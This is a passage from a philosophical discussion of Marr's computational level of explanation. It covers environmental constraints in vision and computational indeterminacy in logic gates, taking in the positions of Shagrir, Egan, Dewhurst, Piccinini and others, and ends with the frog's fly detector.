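
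| Left mark | Partner in pairing A | Disparity in A | Partner in pairing B | Disparity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | R1 | 0 | R4 | 3 |
| L2 | R2 | 0 | R3 | 1 |
| L3 | R3 | 0 | R2 | −1 |
| L4 | R4 | 0 | R1 | −3 |

Pairing A puts all four marks at about the same distance. Pairing B puts them in a line running away from the viewer, and the disparity jumps by two places at every step. Marr reports that people see A and never B.

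With more marks, the correct pairing also stands out statistically. Marr imagines a white surface spattered with black dots. Suppose dots fill a tenth of the positions in each image. The dots in the two images line up at a tenth of the positions when the disparity is correct, but only at about a hundredth, by chance, when it is wrong. Over 200 positions, that is 20 matches compared with about 2. In general, if the dot density is *v*, the proportion of positions that match is *v* at the correct disparity and about *v*² at a wrong one, so the rules pick out the correct matches if disparity stays nearly constant over a large enough area.

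Whether the matching rules pick out the correct pairing depends on the world. A point on a surface has only one position at a time, so a mark in one eye's image should match only one mark in the other's. Matter is cohesive, and the bumps on most surfaces are small compared with their distance from the viewer, so disparity changes slowly except at the boundaries of objects, which take up little of the image. Shagrir and Bechtel add that in a world of spiky objects, there might be no pairing that satisfied the smoothness rule, and if there were one, we would have no reason to think it was correct.

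Describing the algorithm or the nerve cells cannot explain why the matches are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching. The earlier one has a unit for every possible pair. Each unit inhibits competing units along the same lines of sight and excites its neighbors at the same disparity, until the network settles on a consistent set of pairs. The later one compares blurred images before detailed ones. Experiments on human vision convinced Marr that the brain uses something more like the later algorithm, but he did not have to change his explanation of why the matches are correct.

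A mistake about the world can also lead a theorist to the wrong function. In a 1975 model by Dev, units for different depths inhibit one another if they lie in the same direction from the viewer. That would make sense if only one surface were visible in each direction, but someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the water's surface and the bottom. The correct rule is that each visible marking is on either the surface or the bottom. Marr wrote that finding such an assumption and showing that it holds is "precisely what I mean by the computational theory of a process". This is strong evidence that he considered the question why part of the theory.

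### Edges and moving objects

Marr answers his own remark that "we have no right to call these edges" in the same way. Filters of different widths should produce zero-crossings in the same places because, as Burge noted, the physical causes of brightness changes are localized in space. Mathematics alone gives no reason to expect this agreement. Marr therefore treats zero-crossings as signs of something physical only when they appear at the same place and angle in at least two filters of neighboring widths.

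Marr explains the exceptions by their causes too. A wide filter blurs the two sides of a thin bar together, so only narrow filters locate its edges accurately. If a soft shadow falls near a sharp change in pigment, the wide filter's zero-crossings may be displaced from the narrow filter's. Marr starts calling elements of the image description "edges" only after working out how to combine the filters.

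Shagrir describes a world in which this reasoning would fail because reflectance changes sharply within each object's surface, as if every wall and stone had zebra stripes. A retina there could compute the same function, but its zero-crossings would be a poor guide to object boundaries.

In *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, Rumana objects that zero-crossings are not an especially good guide to edges in the actual world. Glare on a surface can produce zero-crossings where there is no edge, and a rounded edge may change the light too gradually to produce any. Machine vision now tends to use other methods, such as John Canny's from 1986. Rumana concludes that Shagrir and Bechtel confuse the task of finding edges with one way to do it, computing Marr's filter. Bechtel and Shagrir therefore go too far when they say that the environment determines which computations a mechanism needs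 to perform. The environment may determine that an animal needs to find edges without determining which of several suitable functions it must compute.

To explain why the retina would compute Marr's filter and not one of these others, we also need to know how much computation each filter requires. The Laplacian treats all directions alike, so it needs only one calculation at each point instead of one for every direction. As Rumana notes, this would not matter to a system with unlimited resources. The facts about the world that Shagrir and Bechtel cite explain why the visual system uses this filter rather than, say, factorization, but not why it uses this filter rather than another edge finder.

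Rumana also thinks edge detection is a poor test case. Marr inferred the task partly from how retinal cells respond, then worked out a possible circuit for those cells partly from the task, so it is no surprise that the task and the circuit fit well. Rumana prefers the barn owl's ability to locate sounds, because scientists can describe the task and the mechanism independently.

Ullman's theory of how we see the shape of moving objects has the same structure as the theory of matching. If an object could change shape freely between views, infinitely many shapes would fit the images the eye receives. Suppose the eye receives three views of four points. Measured relative to the fourth point, the other three have unknown depths in each view, which makes nine unknowns. If the object is rigid, the six distances between the points stay the same across views, which gives twelve equations. When the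 object is far enough away for perspective not to matter, these equations normally determine the depths, except that swapping near and far leaves every distance unchanged. In a passage that Shagrir and Bechtel quote, Ullman calls such constraints "valid assumptions about the environment that are incorporated into the computation".

The constraints also help scientists discover what the visual system computes. Shagrir and Bechtel think it would be practically impossible to work out the function from the activity of nerve cells alone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational models of vision* similarly describes the search for general constraints as part of working out which problems perceptual mechanisms solve in their natural context.

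Some of these relations take research to find. For example, an object on a collision course fills more and more of the view. If its image is 2 degrees wide and growing by 1 degree a second, and its speed is steady, it will arrive in about 2 seconds, whatever its size. Shagrir and Bechtel cite a 1981 study by Lee and Reddish that applied this relation to gannets diving into the sea.

### Relations in the brain and relations in the scene

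Shagrir argues in his 2010 paper that a theorist explains why a function suits a task by showing that the relations between cells resemble the mathematical relations between the things those cells represent. The clearest example is the network that holds the eyes still. Its running total of velocity signals matches the angle of the eyes because position is the integral of velocity.

Shagrir and Bechtel suggest that the visual system works much like a scientific model, which preserves certain relations in whatever it models. Their example is edge detection. The visual system finds the zero-crossings of second derivatives across the retinal image. In the scene, light changes sharply along the boundaries of objects, and these changes can also be described as zero-crossings of second derivatives.

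This account fits eye movements better than edge detection. Position is the integral of velocity in any world, but a boundary between objects is not by definition a sharp change in light, and a white cat on snow has a boundary with hardly any such change. In Shagrir's striped world, the zero-crossings in the retina would still match sharp changes in light, but those changes would no longer be a good sign of boundaries. Explaining edge detection therefore also requires the fact that sharp changes in light and boundaries usually coincide in our world. Calling this rough regularity a shared mathematical structure makes it sound more exact than it is.

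Mirroring is also easy to find. Egan remarks that "homomorphisms are cheap" (a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations). In the earlier example, the network's totals of 10, 15 and 7 match the eyes' positions, but they also match the bank balance of someone who deposits $10, then deposits $5, then withdraws $8. The network keeps the eyes steady because its input pulses accompany their movements and its total controls their muscles.

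Rumana raises the related objection that a structure-preserving mapping is too weak to single out a particular mathematical relation such as Marr's filter. Shagrir's stricter version of the claim, that exactly the same function holds in the brain and in the world, answers this objection. But it does not exclude the bank account, because the same function holds there too.

### Whether Egan already answers the question

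Shagrir and Bechtel think Egan gives a very good account of what function is computed. But they criticize her for disregarding the need to relate that function to the perceiver's surroundings before it can explain edge detection.

This does not fit Egan's more recent work, in which general facts about the environment form the theory's ecological component. A note to "How to Think about Mental Content" counts Ullman's rigidity constraint and Marr's smoothness constraint as part of the theory. In her 2017 paper, Egan adds that Marr's own top level includes such constraints, and she cites a 1995 paper in defense of this reading.

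For the matching problem, her theory would include the pairing function and the facts that marks usually come from features of surfaces, that each such feature has one position, and that most surfaces are smooth. Together these explain why the computed pairs usually come from the same point in the scene. Shagrir and Bechtel give the same explanation. They even agree with her that the content of cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex plays no explanatory role at the computational level and is perhaps only a gloss.

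The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis. Egan starts from a description that applies in any surroundings and adds facts about ours, whereas Shagrir and Bechtel treat those facts as half of the explanation from the start. Marr's writings support both views. *Representing visual information*, an early report by Marr, defines the top level as concerned with what is being computed and why. Its example is the theory of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. That theory contains no facts about surfaces or light, so at least one of Marr's top-level theories had no ecological component.

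In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen thinks Egan still leaves something out. He holds that we understand how perceivers relate to their environment by seeing how mathematical content relates to cognitive content. Egan can describe the same relation causally, by listing which features of the scene normally produce which states. This seems enough to explain the success of matching, but Shagrir's claim about mirroring may require more.

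### Constraints and contents

Shagrir and Bechtel are right that environmental constraints are facts about the physical world and not the contents of representations. The smoothness of most surfaces is a general fact, while a content belongs to a particular state, such as one that represents an edge at a certain place. Marr and Poggio connected each unit in their network to its neighbors at the same disparity. These connections are useful because matter is mostly smooth, but nothing in the network has to represent that smoothness.

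Talk of assumptions can hide this difference. In *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision*, Kroustallis (2006) also divides Marr's top level into a what and a why, but concludes that the explanation depends on a conception of inference much like deduction. If the visual system itself deduced depth from the premise that surfaces are smooth, one of its states would presumably have that premise as its content. But Morton's reply to Kitcher applies here too, because a network can follow the matching rules without going through Marr's argument for them.

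Marr's account of the housefly shows how much facts about the environment can explain. One of the fly's control systems turns it toward a small moving patch, using only the patch's position and speed in the visual field. This leads to an interception if the patch is another fly a few inches away, but fails if it is an elephant 100 yards away, because the system's settings suit a nearby fly. Marr doubts that the fly represents surfaces. We can explain why the system is useful by the fact that small moving patches are often nearby flies, without saying that any state represents a fly. But Marr says that fly vision delivers a representation of the patch's position and speed, so his example still includes some representational content.

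Mirroring is different, because it requires someone to pair neural states with things in the world. One can use this to argue that Shagrir's why depends on content:

1. To show that relations in the brain match relations in the scene, we have to pair states of the brain with things in the scene.
2. Shagrir describes this pairing as representation.
3. On his account, the why consists in showing the match.
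4. So on his account, the why depends on what the states represent.

Shagrir accepts the conclusion in his later book (2022), where he makes representation one of three elements of physical computation, together with mirroring and the implementation of some formal structure. Shagrir and Bechtel are less consistent in their chapter. They give the content of early visual cells no explanatory role, but they also say that representations in the brain stand in for features of the world, and they include this relation in their diagram of edge detection.

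Egan can accept the pairing without calling it representation. She can pair each state with something that normally accompanies it, as smoke accompanies fire. The network's total normally correlates with the position of the eyes, and that correlation is enough to explain why adding up velocities helps to hold them still. The total also correlates with the pull of the eye muscles, so the theorist has to choose between the two. Eye position is the right choice because the network's task is to hold the eyes at an angle.

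So mirroring doesn't by itself bring content back into the explanation of success. Errors are harder for Egan, as they were in the case of the shadow and the crack. If someone presses a finger against an eye and moves it to 12 degrees while the network's total stays at 7, Shagrir can say that the network misrepresents the eye's position. Egan can say only that the usual connection between the total and the eye has failed, unless she adds an interpretation, which she counts as part of the gloss.

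### Whether the level is about purpose

Marr's question why can also seem to be about what vision is for. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) cite the vision scientist Barton Anderson for a teleological reading, which explains what the brain does by its purpose. Anderson argues that theorists can't identify that purpose without reconstructing how natural selection shaped our visual abilities, because otherwise they can't tell the tasks vision evolved to perform from by-products. He doesn't think it is enough to show that a supposed goal fits into a probabilistic model under which the brain's behavior is rational.

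In discussing evolution, Marr notes that a straight stick half under water looks bent to us because our visual processing doesn't correct for refraction. A heron might make this correction, since it catches fish that it first sees from above the surface. The two species may therefore have different visual tasks, although the same laws of optics apply to both.

Marr also claimed that human vision evolved to produce true descriptions of the physical world. Hoffman and Singh (2012) ask why natural selection would have had this result, which Marr said little about. If selection favored quick and useful responses over true descriptions, Marr may have based his theory on the wrong task.

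However, we don't need history to explain why the matching rules work. Smooth surfaces would make them just as reliable in Egan's example of a visual system that appeared by random mutation, provided it appeared in a world like ours. Marr's explanation of why a cash register adds doesn't depend on the history of shops either. Natural selection explains why animals have the mechanism, which is a separate question.

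Anderson's argument is stronger when applied to choosing the task, because a mechanism has many effects and only some of them are what it is for. But researchers can sometimes identify those effects from what the mechanism does now. Shagrir and Bechtel give the example of animal heat, which scientists tried to explain for about a hundred years. They stopped soon after recognizing, around 1930, that heat was a waste product that animals could not use to perform work. Researchers turned to adenosine triphosphate, which stores energy for cells to use. On this account, scientists concluded that heat was waste by studying how living things use energy, without reconstructing a history of selection.

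A teleological reading also doesn't require vision to be the best possible solution to its task. Gilman's *Optimization and simplicity* (1996) discusses the charge that Marr assumed such optimality, an assumption some biologists reject for other organs. Shagrir and Bechtel require only that the function reflect a real relation in the world closely enough to be useful.

Even if Anderson is right, it doesn't follow that visual states have content. Egan accepts that a mechanism can be an adaptation and that its existence then has a teleological explanation, but draws no conclusion from this about what its states represent. The heart evolved to pump blood, but no state of the heart represents blood. Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, do base content on evolutionary function. On their view, a state whose function is to occur when there is an edge can misrepresent by occurring when there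 isn't one. Getting from Anderson's reading to Burge's would require a theory of that kind as well as an evolutionary history of the eye.

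## One device that computes several functions

Egan and Shagrir agree that the "what" of Marr's computational level is a mathematical function. For many devices, though, several functions fit the physical workings equally well, which philosophers call computational indeterminacy. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) say it occurs when a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which one it is actually computing. Shagrir has argued since 2001 that what a device's states represent helps settle which function it computes. If he is right, a theorist who wants to name one function, as Marr did for the retina, may have to rely on representational content.

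The problem takes two forms, one for each step in Egan's account of how physical systems compute. Relabeling assigns different numbers or truth values to the same types of state, so it changes the interpretation function. Regrouping sorts the physical conditions into different types, so it changes the realization function.

### Relabeling a gate

A logic gate is a small circuit that typically turns two signals into one, where each signal counts as true or false. An AND gate outputs true only when both inputs are true, and an OR gate outputs true when at least one input is. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate that works with low voltages (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high voltages (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

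| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The device is an AND gate if high voltage means true and an OR gate if low voltage means true. The voltages are the same either way, and nothing about 1.2 volts makes it true or false. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

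Some functions stay the same under relabeling. The device Facchin discussed, which turns each of its two states into the other, computes negation whichever state we call true. A device with three inputs whose output agrees with the majority of its inputs also computes the same function under both labelings. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf add that any circuit built only from such components computes a function that relabeling does not change. But of the sixteen functions that take two truth values to one, only four stay the same, and each of these ignores one of its inputs.

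### Regrouping the voltages

Shagrir introduces the other form of the problem with a circuit from the philosopher Ned Block that adds two binary digits. An AND gate on the left and an XOR gate on the right receive the same pair of inputs. The XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Together, the two gates' outputs give the sum in binary, so 1 and 1 produce 10, or two.

In *Content Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir then supposes that each gate distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). The table shows how the circuit responds, and what it computes if we set the boundary between 0 and 1 at 5 volts or at 2.5.

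| Inputs, in either order | Left gate | Right gate | Divided at 5 volts | Divided at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0, 0 → 00 | 0, 0 → 00 |
| low, medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 00 | 0, 1 → 11 |
| low, high | medium | high | 0, 1 → 01 | 0, 1 → 11 |
| medium, medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 00 | 1, 1 → 11 |
| medium, high | medium | high | 0, 1 → 01 | 1, 1 → 11 |
| high, high | high | medium | 1, 1 → 10 | 1, 1 → 11 |

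If voltages below 5 volts count as 0 and those above count as 1, the circuit adds its inputs. If the threshold is 2.5 volts instead, the circuit is a pair of OR gates that always give the same output. Suppose the inputs are 4 volts and 7 volts. The same physical event is then the addition of 0 and 1 under the 5-volt threshold, and two computations of 1 OR 1, each giving 1, under the 2.5-volt threshold.

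Dewhurst (2016) points out in *Individuation Without Representation* that we can also relabel the circuit after regrouping it, which makes four descriptions in all. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs are the same.

| Division | Lower voltages are 0 | Lower voltages are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At 5 volts | AND and XOR (an adder) | OR and XNOR |
| At 2.5 volts | OR and OR | AND and AND |

Shagrir's claim is much weaker than one he attributes to the philosopher John Searle, that a wall runs a word-processing program because some pattern in its molecules matches the program's structure. Each description of the circuit groups neighboring voltages together and correctly predicts how the circuit responds to every input. Shagrir does not claim that all physical systems allow this, but he thinks engineers could probably build a larger circuit of the same kind for any program, which might be wasteful.

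Regrouping can also change what a state stands for without changing the function. In his 2022 book, Shagrir describes a gate whose output is high when both inputs are high, low when at least one input is low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are medium, the gate takes 0 and 0 to 0 on the first grouping, and 1 and 1 to 1 on the second.

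### How content might select the function

Shagrir's argument from these cases has five steps:

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once, as the circuit implements both an adder and a pair of OR gates.
2. When scientists explain how a system performs a task, they treat only the structure that serves that task as its computation.
3. The system's internal properties cannot select this structure, because they support all the structures equally.
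4. So something else helps to determine what the system computes.
5. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

The case of Mary and Paul supported the claim that scientists count only one structure. Shagrir also imagines a manufacturer whose sensors all work by computing the same function. If the manufacturer later found that some of them could also be described as computing another function, we would still say that all the sensors had been doing the same computation. Shagrir does not think this makes computation depend on the observer. Scientists choose which task to explain, but they cannot explain how the circuit adds by describing it as two OR gates.

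Shagrir reaches the claim about content by ruling out alternatives. The sensors that feed a system do not determine its computation, because different sensors could deliver the same signals. The stimuli that reach the senses and the movements that result usually vary continuously, so they are compatible with any grouping of the states between them. The remaining candidates are the features of the environment and, in some creatures, the conscious experiences that accompany the system's states. He says these are the features we associate with content.

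But a feature can be associated with content without being content. Shagrir's argument by elimination supports the claim that facts about the device's surroundings matter, but he needs a further reason to call those facts semantic.

### Why colors and shapes make no difference

Shagrir, unlike Burge, holds that changing what a system's states represent alters the computation only if the change divides those states differently. Suppose the three voltage ranges in a detector's output correlate with the following kinds of object.

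| Case | Low | Medium | High | Where content divides the voltages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | green | green | red | 5 volts |
| Shapes replace colors | round | round | rectangular | 5 volts |
| Medium changes class | green | red | red | 2.5 volts |

Replacing colors with shapes would keep low and medium in the same class, so the left gate of the circuit would still be an AND gate. Moving medium from green to red would put it in the same class as high, and the same gate would become an OR gate. For Shagrir, the formal features of content that matter are facts like these about how values are grouped into classes. An AND gate mirrors the intersection of two classes, and an OR gate mirrors their union.

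Egan privately asked Shagrir why facts about classes should count as content. Shagrir replied that these facts are part of the mathematical structure of the things represented. He added that even if they are not content, changing what some of the states represent can change the classes, and therefore the computation.

A harder problem is that any two things belong to some class together, and members of one class can often be divided into narrower classes. Red and green things are all colored, and green things can be light or dark. To say that low and medium have the same content, we first need to know that they both represent green and not two shades of it. So Shagrir's theory removes the indeterminacy only if content is already quite definite. Burge and Segal's dispute over whether a state represents a shadow or just a thin dark mark suggests that content is often not that definite.

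The philosopher Mark Sprevak defended a more modest requirement in 2010, as Dewhurst reports. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts represents 1 and 0 volts represents 0, but OR if the assignment is reversed. Sprevak concludes that identifying a computation requires at least this minimal content. Egan calls it mathematical content, and she can accept his conclusion without mentioning anything in the world. Sprevak's argument becomes a problem for her only if 5 volts represents 1 because of what it represents in the world.

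### Counting only what the descriptions share

Dewhurst thinks we never have to choose between AND and OR, because he identifies the computation with the physical pattern rather than the logical function. He agrees that the logical function is indeterminate until we assign content. For Shagrir's circuit, the physical pattern is the full list of responses to low, medium and high voltages. Physical patterns also distinguish Sprevak's gate from its mirror image, a gate whose output is 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Either gate could serve as an AND gate in some machine, but someone who put both into the same machine could easily tell them apart.

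Fresco, Copeland and Wolf object that Dewhurst's view distinguishes computations too finely. On his view, two AND gates would compute different functions if one ran on 0 to 10 volts and the other on 50 to 100, and no electrical gate could compute the same function as one that ran on water pressure. His view also implies that an AND gate and an OR gate can compute the same function, since they may be physically identical. Dewhurst could accept this last implication, because he does not define computations by their logical functions. But he admits that his view might imply that no two physical systems perform the same computation. He suggests either letting experts decide which physical differences matter or accepting the implication, and says he is unsure which is better.

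Coelho Mollo avoids part of this problem by ignoring the actual voltages. In his version, the computation is a table like the one for Shagrir's circuit, but with labels such as A, B and C in place of low, medium and high. An electrical circuit and a hydraulic one can then share a computation if their tables match. Shagrir also counts the philosopher Colin Klein among those who leave the interpretation out of computational theories. The title of Klein's paper calls the relation between the competing descriptions "isomorphism, not indeterminacy", meaning they have the same structure.

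This is a good answer to relabeling. Once we know how a gate responds to every pair of voltages, learning that it is an AND gate does not help us predict its next output. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf 2024) quotes Piccinini, who calls relabeling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that does not alter how a system works. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf reply that saying a brain structure computes either AND or OR is less informative than saying which, and that scientists should look for further evidence, for example in neighboring structures. But such evidence would be about how the structure is connected to other things, and Dewhurst can accept it as part of a larger explanation.

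The answer works less well for regrouping. We can derive both the adder and the OR gates from a list of responses to three ranges of voltage, but we can no longer say that this circuit and an ordinary two-range adder compute the same thing. Dewhurst accepts this and says they share only an algorithm. Shagrir objects that scientists explain how Block's circuit adds by citing its AND and XOR gates, and regard this explanation as computational. Egan should agree, because she counts learning that a network integrates as an explanation, even though many different networks could integrate.

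### Sensors, muscles and an arm that moves by degrees

Piccinini accepts that one device can implement several functions and that something outside the device helps determine which one counts as its computation. He thinks the device's immediate connections are enough to settle this. For a calculator these might be the keyboard and display, and for a brain they are the sensory receptors and muscle fibers. Suppose the left gate of Shagrir's circuit controls an arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and medium outputs then have the same effect, which is a reason to group them and call the device an AND gate, regardless of what any state represents.

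Shagrir replies with the example of a gate whose output moves an arm. In the version that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf describe, a low output moves the arm by up to 45 degrees, a medium output by 45 to 90 degrees, and a high output by more than 90. The gate computes AND if we count only the largest movements as movements, and OR if we also count the medium ones. Someone who recorded every voltage and angle would still not know which way of counting to choose.

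Piccinini answers that a system usually performs its maximal task, the one that uses all the differences between its inputs and outputs. The gate would then compute a three-valued function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt that systems always do this. The arithmetic unit in a computer's processor typically does less than its inputs allow, and natural selection does not guarantee efficient designs. But Piccinini seems to be right about this arm, because only the three-valued function predicts roughly how far it will move and so explains more than AND or OR.

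Shagrir also describes a case where content and connections lead to different groupings of the outputs. A low output represents apples, and medium and high outputs represent oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. To explain how the device sorts fruit, scientists would describe it as an OR gate, although describing it as an AND gate would explain the arm's movement. Shagrir concludes that content determines the computation when the task is to sort fruit.

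The example shows that the best description depends on what we want to explain. It is weaker evidence about content, because Shagrir stipulates that medium outputs represent oranges. Something would have to justify that, such as the fact that oranges normally cause medium outputs. Piccinini or Egan could then use that causal fact to group medium outputs with high ones, without mentioning representation.

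### Plankton that look for food or avoid a crowd

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf agree with Shagrir that sensors and muscles do not always settle which function a system computes, but they use biological function, not content, to decide. They imagine a species of plankton with two light sensors. It drifts if neither sensor detects light, swims upward if both detect bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. This is the same pattern as the left gate of Shagrir's circuit, with light as the input and movement as the output.

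| What the behavior is for | Inputs that count as 1 | Outputs that count as 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding food near the surface | bright light | swimming upward | AND |
| Getting away from competitors | dim or bright light | moving sideways or upward | OR |

They say the mechanism computes AND if natural selection favored it for bringing the plankton to food, and OR if selection favored it for spreading the plankton out. The same mechanism could also acquire both functions over time without changing physically. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf recommend considering the inside of the system first and looking at the wider environment only if that is not enough. The inside might be enough if, for example, a later mechanism in the plankton responded to any output above drifting, which would be a reason to group sideways with upward.

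This proposal shows that facts about the environment can select a grouping without any claim that the plankton represents food or competitors, which weakens the last step of Shagrir's argument. But the plankton example has the same difficulty as the arm example, because the plankton does three different things. Even in the story about food, moving sideways is a way to explore, while drifting is not, so a function with three values would explain the search for food better than AND does. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf think the behaviors we want to explain favor a two-valued function, but this seems to depend on how much detail we want about the behavior.

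In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo raises a different problem for theories that combine computation with biological purpose. We describe computations without regard to what a device is made of, but purposes depend on the physical properties of its parts. This seems to rule out a biological function to compute, but Coelho Mollo argues that there is no real conflict and that physical systems can have this function. Egan's visual system that appears by random mutation is a harder case for the approach, because it has no history of selection that could favor one grouping.

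### The exchange between Shagrir and Egan

In her 2025 book, Egan dismissed strange interpretations of a device, arguing that they explain nothing. In January 2026, Shagrir responded with an example of a gate that has two useful interpretations. The gate, S, receives signals from two pressure sensors on the grasping surface of an arm. Its output is low only when both inputs are low. In the first arrangement, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. In the second, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

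| Pressure on the arm | First arrangement: inputs → output | Arm | Second arrangement: inputs → output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| left side only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right side only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| both sides | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

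We would explain the first arm's movement by saying that S computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that S computes AND. Shagrir argues that the difference must come from outside S, because S is the same gate in both arrangements. He attributes the difference to high voltages representing pressure in the first arrangement and low voltages representing it in the second.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that the outside facts, which she regards as causal, may support interpreting the gate as representing pressure, but she denies that this interpretation explains the gate's behavior. She writes that once we have specified how S behaves under different voltages, "there is nothing indeterminate about S's computational description".

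Part of this reply is mistaken. Egan says that S receives high voltages in the first arrangement and low voltages in the second, and that it can be interpreted as an OR gate under some input voltages and an AND gate under others. But as the table shows, S receives every combination of voltages in both arrangements, and its response to each combination is the same in both. So we cannot tell from its responses alone whether to call it an OR gate or an AND gate.

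The causal connections to the sensors and the arm distinguish the two arrangements. We can say that pressure makes a sensor send a low voltage without saying that the voltage represents pressure. So Egan can still reject Shagrir's appeal to content, but only if she relies on the wiring around S as well as on S itself, much as Piccinini does.

Even the wiring does not rule out every relabeling. In the second arrangement, the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides, so it stays still if at least one side has none. The whole system computes AND if pressure and movement count as true, and OR if the absence of each counts as true. Both descriptions fit all the causal facts. We prefer AND because we want to explain why the arm moves, but someone who wanted to know why it so often stays still might prefer OR.

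Shagrir's appeal to content also leaves open which voltage counts as true. On his account, one voltage represents pressure and the other represents its absence, but we still need a convention that the presence of pressure counts as true. Supporters of content and supporters of causal facts both need this convention, so relabeling gives no reason to prefer either view.

Egan's reply does not address regrouping, since S has only two ranges of voltage. If we apply her answer to the three-state adder, the complete account of how the circuit responds to voltages is just the table of low, medium and high responses, which fits both the adder and the pair of OR gates. If Egan says that the table is the computation, she has adopted something like Coelho Mollo's view, and on that view the three-state circuit does not compute the same function as an ordinary adder. To say that the circuit adds, she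 needs another fact, such as that the display shows a 1 only when the voltage is above 5 volts.

Egan could often find such a fact in whatever receives the device's output. When nothing there has a threshold, as with the arm that moves by degrees, she could appeal to the ability she wants to explain. This fits her view that a mechanism computes a function in the course of exercising an ability in a particular environment. It also fits *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, where Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also single out one computational description. But Egan would then have to give up the claim that a device's responses to voltages settle everything.

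### Whether the function stays in the theory

Egan's short answer to Shagrir fits badly with her claim that mathematical content belongs to the theory. If the responses to voltages completely determine what S computes, then S computes the same thing in both arrangements, and the theory cannot specify OR for one and AND for the other. Truth values would then be only a convenient way to describe the gate, as Shagrir warned. If the theory does specify which function S computes, it has to include facts about the wiring and a choice about which events count as true.

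Curtis-Trudel accepts this kind of choice, holding that a system has a unique computational identity, but only relative to a labeling scheme. One difficulty, according to Shagrir, is that positions like this are apparently not realist enough for Egan. But a choice of labels need not make a device's structure any less real, just as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit does not change the temperature. Egan still cannot say that S's computing AND rather than OR is as independent of us as the fact that its output is low only when both inputs are low.

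Marr's filter is less vulnerable to relabeling than a logic gate. If we multiply all the numbers assigned to its inputs and outputs by 2, or by −1, the device still computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. In the one-row example, changing the brightness values from 10 and 50 to −10 and −50 changes the second differences from 40 and −40 to −40 and 40, which are correct for the new values. More complicated changes, such as replacing each input with its logarithm, would require a different formula. The retina's workings therefore do not determine a unique formula, but this one holds for any unit of brightness and whichever direction we call positive.

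How to group physical states is a more practical question for the retina. If we distinguish many levels of activity in its cells, their outputs can give the approximate values of the filter. If we distinguish only two, above and below the level that stands for zero, the same cells give only the sign of each value. That would be enough to locate zero-crossings, but not to tell a sharp change in brightness from a faint one. A theorist can investigate whether later stages of vision respond to the size of the output or only to its sign. The answer would be a reason to choose one function over the other without first deciding whether the cells represent edges.

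## Whether content belongs to the theory or to a commentary on it

Vision scientists often say that a cell represents an edge, even when they could describe its calculation without saying so. If content is not part of the theory, Egan has to explain why they do. Egan (2010) argued in *Computational models* that content is a gloss on the description of a computation, and later told a reader that a gloss is just "an informal characterization".

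### What a gloss does

A gloss mainly connects a mechanism with the ability that scientists set out to explain. They want to know how people see where a table ends, but their theory of the mechanism describes filters, numbers and cells. Saying that a structure in the mechanism represents an edge shows how the theory bears on the original question. Egan calls content "connective tissue" for this reason.

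A gloss also lets us distinguish a mechanism's correct runs from its mistaken ones. The theory describes a chain of causes, which is neither right nor wrong. Once we say that a structure represents an edge, we can call a run correct when an edge causes the structure and mistaken when glare does.

In an unfinished theory, content can stand in for details that nobody has worked out yet. Scientists can say that people see shape from shading before they know which function the visual system computes or which cells compute it. They can then use that description to guide their search for the function and the cells.

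Egan thinks Marr chose contents with such purposes in mind. Where a structure reliably accompanied something in the scene, such as the slant of a surface, Marr said the structure represented that thing. Some zero-crossings are only by-products of forming the image, so he said only that zero-crossings represent features of the image. Matthen disagrees about how much convenience guided Marr's choices. He thinks that "edge" in Marr's account of early vision simply means whatever in the scene causes a sharp change in brightness, and that later stages determine whether it is a boundary or something else.

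Egan claims that causal connections limit the content a gloss can assign to a device's states, but do not fully determine it. For example, to say that a device represents share prices, we would need evidence that its states follow the market, which would normally require some causal connection with the market.

### The frog's detector

When a fly passes a frog, certain cells fire and the frog's tongue shoots out. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the cells' activity represents. The main candidates are a fly, food and a small dark moving thing. Each implies a different judgment about what the frog does, and Egan matches each to a different scientific aim.

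| Content | What the scientist wants to explain | Frog snaps at drifting soot | Frog snaps at a poisoned fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | The frog's role in its environment | Mistake | Correct |
| Food | How the process helps the frog survive | Mistake | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | How the detector works | Correct | Correct |

Egan's argument from this case has five steps:

1. In the frog's normal surroundings, flies, food and small dark moving things all accompany the same internal state.
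2. Facts about the state's causes, history and structure leave more than one of these contents open.
3. Scientists choose among them according to what they want to explain.
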